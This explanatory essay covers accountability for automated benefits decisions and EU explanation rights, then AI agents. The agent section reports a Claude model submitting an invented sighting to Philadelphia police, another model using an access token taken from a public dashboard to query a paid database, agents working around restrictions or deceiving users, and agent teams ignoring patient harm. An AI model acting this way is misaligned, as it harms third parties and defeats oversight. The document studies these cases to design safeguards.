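Someone may owe the tenant money without deserving blame, and some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves blame for what a learning machine does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user by explaining how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

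Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which costs the company a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. A machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so an error is not necessarily a defect. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of harmful machine actions to be responsible for them. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

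*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "fatalists", who agree that the gap cannot be closed, from "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. Between these positions, Tigard treats responsibility as a forward-looking matter of putting things right, and Goetze argues that people can bear vicarious responsibility for a machine because they are morally entangled with it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps, which concern blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. Closing one need not close the others. For example, an agency might explain an error fully to parliament even though no individual deserves punishment for it. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), no solution to the moral problem has yet won enough support to settle it.

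For most of the decisions that matter to the tenant, the gap looks narrower than Matthias suggests. The agency may be unable to predict whom its software will wrongly refuse, but if tests show that the software wrongly refuses 1% of claims, the agency knows to expect about 1,000 wrongful refusals in 100,000 claims. Its director chose to run that risk and could have prepared for it. Matthias accepts part of this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without an adequate warning. Much benefits software also doesn't learn while in use. Robodebt, for example, applied a fixed formula that government lawyers had questioned before the scheme began.

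The argument is stronger for systems that keep changing after an organisation has tested them. The French Constitutional Council's limit on self-revising algorithms can be seen as a way to prevent the gap.

### Blaming the nearest human

Philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody is a suitable target. One danger is that they will punish whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

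One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that the safety system had started. But a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

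Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided the next year not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had designed a job that required watching a car drive itself for hours, which people do badly.

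These few famous accidents were chosen to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators become scapegoats. But the same conditions are easy to recognise in a benefits office. The official who signed the tenant's refusal signs 200 a day, and the agency can discipline that official without changing the software or the workload. That does not help the tenant, and a namesake's salary will still end up in someone else's file.

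### Finding out that a machine was involved

The tenant has to know about an automated decision before she can contest it. The GDPR requires deployers to disclose solely automated decisions when they collect people's data and again on request. Rijo writes that most people discover such a decision by asking to see their data, which they will only do if they already suspect something. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require deployers of the high-risk systems in Annex III to tell people when the software only assists an official.

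A deployer normally has a month to answer a request for data. If the tenant also has a month to appeal, she may miss the deadline by waiting for the answer. She would do better to send the data request and the appeal on the same day and add her arguments later.

Dushi (2022), in *Human Rights in the Era of Automated Decision Making and Predictive Technologies*, argues that the right to an effective remedy in the European Convention on Human Rights implies a reasoned, individual decision that the person affected can contest. An opaque system can deprive a person of that remedy even if she keeps a formal right to appeal. In 2025, the EU's highest court adopted similar reasoning about automated decisions.

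### What the deployer must explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union describes how a mobile operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her finances too poorly. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and in October 2019 an Austrian court agreed that the agency had not told her enough, having said only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had told CK nothing more. The information she did have showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

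CK sued again. An expert advising the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether its explanation was true.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The deployer must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The deployer must do this even if the process is complicated. Sending her the formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and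 intelligible.

The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. This would work well for the tenant. If the agency wrote that she would have qualified with a recorded income of €1,900 instead of €3,100, she would see at once that the higher figure was not hers.

Explaining what would have changed a decision works less well when a score has many ingredients. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and an applicant has 54. She would have scored 8 more points with three more years at her present address, or 7 more without an unpaid bill on her record. Both explanations are true, but if the bill belongs to somebody else, only the second reveals the mistake. She therefore also needs the data themselves, which the GDPR separately entitles her to see and check.

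The words "actually applied" matter because the favourable result CK received did not match the refusal. If the operator relied on a different result, the agency has to explain how it arrived at that one, not give a plausible account of another calculation. But CK cannot detect a false account without help from someone who can examine the system.

### When the explanation is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold further details as a trade secret. The Court held that a deployer that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

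This lets a judge check other people's scores, as the expert wanted, without necessarily passing them to CK. But CK may then have to trust a check that she cannot repeat, and she needs a legal proceeding to get even that check.

An Austrian court soon applied the judgment to another person's complaint. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that a credit agency denied making automated decisions and invoked trade secrecy, but did not specify what was secret or submit it to the court, despite repeated requests. The person had complained in December 2018. On 28 May 2025, almost six and a half years later, the court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

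### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in C-203/22 applies to decisions made solely by automated means, including scores on which a customer such as a bank draws strongly. The tenant may not have this right if an official really weighs the software's advice before refusing her. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for cases like hers. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a deployer that bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system must explain, on request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

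The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. EU or national law may restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, notes that a system in a listed area can escape the high-risk label, and therefore the right, if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment. A supplier might claim this exemption for software that only attaches income records to a file, although that is the step that went wrong in the tenant's case. AlgoSoc still considers the right useful because it covers partly automated decisions and some that involve no personal data.

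It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* implies that the article has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed parts of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. The Act's exemption for older systems may delay the right further, although FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. A deployer could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect yet, and a court may have to decide.

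### From explanation to compensation

Once the tenant knows which figure is wrong, she can ask the agency to correct it, appeal against the refusal and have a person reconsider the decision. The GDPR guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent, so her right to human review depends on the statute that authorised the automation. Her right to an explanation applies whichever exception the agency relied on.

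If she wins after four months, the agency owes her €2,400 in unpaid benefit at €600 a month. This is her ordinary entitlement, and any damages are additional. Damages under the GDPR can cover financial loss, such as €180 in bank charges, and distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that compensation requires harm as well as a breach, but that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

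If she has been evicted, she must also prove that the refusal caused the eviction. If she can claim only €180 and a modest sum for distress, a lawyer may cost more than she would win. A provisional payment while the appeal is pending would protect her better than damages later.

### Who appeals, and what appeals leave alone

Huq had already objected that wealth and education influence who appeals. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* extends the argument to the grades that schools and exam boards estimated with statistics in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. If the estimates favoured wealthy schools, as critics alleged, appeals would let well-off parents challenge low grades but leave other wealthy pupils' inflated grades untouched, so the final grades could be less fair than the machine's.

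Suppose software wrongly refuses benefits to 500 people who have good access to advice and 500 who do not. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second appeal, and 80% of appeals succeed, the agency corrects 160 mistakes in the first group and 40 in the second. That leaves 340 and 460 people without their money. Appeals have made the errors more unequal, but they have also helped 200 people and hurt none of the other claimants. Abolishing them would restore equality by making those 200 people worse off. The objection that appeals increase inequality is stronger for university places, because a pupil who wins an appeal may take a place from one who did not know how to appeal.

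Huq also objects that individual appeals don't repair the system. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and roughly 85% of those labels, or about 34,000, were false. No appeals office could sensibly review that many cases one at a time. When people worked with MiDAS, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. The Psyche essay describes this as little better than flipping a coin, but the lower error rate seems to conflict with its claim that human review tends to add mistakes. The people may have handled different cases, so the figures cannot settle whether it does.

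The essay proposes a compulsory audit or an ombudsman instead of individual lawsuits. Sweden's experience with its Equality Ombudsman suggests that such bodies can be ineffective too. Individual cases also sometimes expose a fault in the whole system. In a case about one woman's debt, Australia conceded that Robodebt's method was unlawful. However, she had help from a legal aid organisation, which fits Huq's point about resources.

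### Collective complaints and correcting the whole system

The GDPR lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, as the Uber drivers did, and countries may allow such organisations to act without being asked. This spreads the cost and brings in expertise. Another EU law lets consumer organisations seek injunctions against businesses and compensation from them, but the tenant cannot use it against a public agency.

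An organisation's support for a complaint does not guarantee a result that protects others. noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, backed a customer whom an energy supplier had rejected because of an automated score from the credit agency KSV1870. The data protection authority reprimanded both companies and ordered both to explain their decisions, so neither could shift responsibility to the other. But the accompanying ban on scoring without consent protects only the person who complained (datenschutz-notizen, *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*), so other customers would have to bring their own complaints.

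Courts can also order a state to fix the system behind a wrongful decision. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action over care budgets for people with developmental disabilities, a federal court in Idaho found in 2016 that the state's budget formula was so unreliable that it violated due process. It ordered the state to fix the formula and test it regularly. The European Court of Human Rights can use one case to identify a fault that affects many people and tell the state to correct it for all of them. It first did so in *Broniowski v. Poland* (2004), a property dispute that affected nearly 80,000 people.

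Such orders cover people who never complained, but they take years, and judges may struggle to tell whether new software has fixed the fault. An order that only improves the software does nothing for past claimants. If 100 tenants were refused because of a namesake's salary and eight of them appealed, the other 92 will be paid only if the agency is required to look for them. It could find them by searching its old refusals for income records that match the claimant's name but not their date of birth.

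## What changes when an AI agent acts and passes tasks on by itself?

The agency could give the search for those 92 tenants to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as using software or websites, with little step-by-step instruction. An official might type, "Find everyone we refused because of a namesake's salary and get them paid." This leaves the agent to choose the steps. It might search the old files, as the official expected, but it might also email the employers of the people whose salaries ended up in the wrong files to ask for the employees' dates of birth. Those people have never claimed anything, and their employers would wonder why a benefits office was asking about them.

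A single delegated decision is easier to keep within limits than an agent's actions. Software that decides a claim can grant it, refuse it or refer it to an official, and the person affected is usually the claimant. A team writing an impact assessment can consider each possible result. An agent can take any step that its access allows, so the team has to consider everything it could do with its email account, passwords and web browser.

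Agents sometimes take steps their users did not intend. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. It does not count the tasks that went well, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is. It also leaves out agents that harm somebody else while doing what their user wants, for instance by collecting gossip about a rejected tenant for a landlord, although human rights law is also concerned with that harm.

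### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic, the American company that made the model, was testing it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open cases.

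Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account of the tip. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a culprit. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The tip was too vague to point to anyone, and it was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. But a false lead can take up time that detectives need for real ones, which matters to the victim's family because the right to life requires states to investigate killings effectively. A resident of the street could also have faced questioning, or worse, because of an invented sighting. Many such tips would be a bigger problem. If a police force receives 50 real tips a month and agents add 450 invented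 ones, detectives who spend 20 minutes on each tip will lose 150 hours a month to the invented ones.

Nobody at Anthropic chose to contact the police, but the company had let the model act on live websites picked at random. It had forbidden the model to open or log in to accounts, buy things, give out personal data or make "destructive" submissions. These instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and a model could easily take "destructive" to mean deleting or damaging something. A list of forbidden acts allows anything left off it by mistake. Caputo instead takes from administrative law the rule that delegation should serve specific and limited purposes. "Perform example tasks on random webpages" hardly meets that standard.

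Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed alongside the tip to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence explains a case in which another model, Claude Mythos 5, took an access token (a kind of digital key) from a state agency's public dashboard and queried its database without paying the fee, but it doesn't explain the tip, where Claude faced no restriction. Anthropic thinks Claude was apparently just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though a detective reading the form could not have known that.

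Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police were unlikely to find it first because the notification email had gone to spam. News reports say Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The company says it did so on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

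Most of the delay was in detection. Anthropic had kept the record that revealed the false tip, but nobody noticed what was in it for ten weeks, most likely because nobody was looking for this kind of mistake. Anthropic had been searching its records for cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, after which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. By 9 September, the company had found nothing as severe as the four break-ins it already knew about. A search for break-ins could easily miss a form that a model had filled in.

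In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judges that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for this tip, but Anthropic was unusually well placed to find it because it had built the model, set the task and kept the logs. When several companies share those roles, each may have only part of the record.

### When every agent does only its own job

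The model that wrote the tip worked alone, but organisations can also divide a task among several agents. Suppose the housing agency uses one agent to collect income records, a second to apply the income limit and a third to write the letter. If the first adds the salary of someone with the same name to the tenant's file, the second will calculate correctly from the wrong figure, and the third will clearly explain a refusal that leaves the tenant without rent money.

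*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents neglect safety more than a single agent does. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

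The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between staying within the budget and catching more sepsis cases. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget would pay for treating only 14. A program that stayed within it would therefore miss at least half the cases. Catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. They typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent, which means 16 or 17 more missed cases among 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

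The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that did well on one task will do well on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely to do each of these. When team members did notice harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

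The table shows each arrangement's percentage-point gain over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, across all five models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after allowing for differences in testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
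| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Before dividing up the work, the project manager wrote the document, which set out what the finished program had to achieve. The document seems to have made agents more cautious without making them check more. The gain from the group chat could be due to chance.

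The researchers also tried more obvious remedies, which did not reliably close the gap: having agents review each other's work, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring agents to report concerns to the project manager. One agent with clear responsibility and the power to act did more good than eight agents that had each been told they were responsible.

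The explanation is less certain than the gap itself. The researchers did not randomly assign testing or fixing, so something else may have caused both the better behaviour and the better results. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence. In the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. All the agents were Claude models, and other companies' agents may behave differently.

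For the housing agency, the experiment suggests giving one agent the whole file and the power to stop a refusal. That agent could compare the recorded salary with the payslips before the letter goes out. But it could not compensate the tenant or answer to a court, so the agency would still need a person responsible for the team.

### Is an agent's step a "decision"?

While handling one claim, an agent may choose which database to open, which of two people with the same name is the claimant and when to stop looking. Most of these steps lack the significant effects needed for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. But by the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, picking the wrong person could itself be a decision if it leads to the claim being refused and no official really checks. The exception in the ICO's draft guidance for machines that only apply a simple human rule is unlikely to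 cover an agent that chooses its own steps.

Article 22 would not cover the Philadelphia tip even if the same thing had happened in Europe. The model made a false statement that might have influenced the police, but it did not decide anything about anyone. Similarly, the agency needs a legal basis for disclosing personal data in an email to a namesake's employer, but Article 22 does not require a human to approve the email. Rules on automated decisions therefore miss much of the harm that agents can do, and the people affected have to rely on more general law, such as the right to privacy.

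### When one agent hires another

An agent may also pass part of its task to an agent that another company runs. Neither agent is a legal person, so neither can be the deployer or owe the tenant anything. If the housing agency's agent asks a data company's agent to confirm an address, the agency remains the deployer of its own agent, and the data company is probably the deployer of the data company's agent.

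The GDPR already has rules for chains of contractors. Suppose the agency pays a contractor to run its agent. The contractor may not bring in another company to handle the tenant's data without the agency's written authorisation. The contractor must also impose the same data protection duties on that company, and is liable to the agency if the company breaches them. The agency may give a general authorisation, but the contractor must then announce each new company in time for the agency to object. An agent that finds a service online and immediately sends it the tenant's income leaves the agency no time to object. The contractor could solve this by letting the agent choose only from a list of services the agency has already approved.

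The GDPR does not cover purely personal activities, and the AI Act does not treat people who use AI for such activities as deployers. If a man asks his agent to find out what his sister's new boyfriend earns, the boyfriend may have to look for a company in the chain that broke the law, or sue under ordinary privacy law.

Regulators have begun to address AI agents, though not yet with binding rules. In a January 2026 report, the ICO said that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they use, but acknowledged that it can be difficult to work out who is responsible for what along the supply chain. The same month, Singapore published a voluntary framework that recommends limiting what agents can access and deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval.

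### Limits, records and approval

The most dependable way to limit an agent is to make the unwanted action impossible. If the housing agency's agent can read income records but has no email account, it cannot write to anyone's employer, however it interprets its instructions. Anthropic took this approach after the false tip, switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked every case it had described, but a test on known cases cannot show how well the tools will handle new ones.

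When agents work in teams, narrow limits on each agent's authority can leave problems unaddressed. The agents in the sepsis experiment often left problems alone because those problems were outside their assigned tasks, which is how an agent with limited authority is supposed to behave. The agency can reduce this risk by letting one agent read everything and stop the process, without letting it contact outsiders or change the original records.

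Each time an agent passes on a task, the agency could also log who passed it to whom, for what purpose, with which data and permissions, and for how long. The receiving agent should never get wider permissions than the one that passed on the task. An agent that may read the tenant's records but not alter them could not have another agent alter them. Someone would still have to review this log, but an auditor could use it to trace the wrong salary back to the step where it entered the file and to the official who set the goal.

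Human approval can stop a harmful act before it happens. Someone who saw that a model was about to send the police an invented witness statement would almost certainly have refused. One objection is that approval becomes a formality when requests are frequent. If an agent takes 40 steps on each of 50 claims a day, an official who must approve every step gets 2,000 requests and has less than 13 seconds for each in a seven-hour day. If the official must approve only steps that affect someone outside the agency, and each claim has two, that leaves 100 requests and about four minutes for each.

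Caputo suggests something similar for companies that use AI to allocate their safety testing. The system would have to explain its allocations, but a human would need to approve only very large changes. In a benefits office, though, the size of an action is a poor guide to whether it needs approval, because one short email can lead to someone losing their job. The agency would do better to require approval for certain kinds of action, such as sending a message, submitting a form, making a payment or sharing personal data.

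The agent should not decide whether approval is necessary, since it may not recognise that an act affects anybody. Separate software can hold back every outgoing message until a person has seen it. That person also needs to know what the message will do, because they are more likely to approve "Submit form?" than "Tell the police that you saw a murder suspect?", even when both describe the same act. The agency can also test officials by planting requests they ought to refuse, just as it would plant faulty files.

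When searching for the 92 tenants, the agent could go through the agency's old refusals without asking for approval at each step. It would need the official's approval before writing to a namesake's employer, and the official should refuse because the tenants can supply their own payslips.
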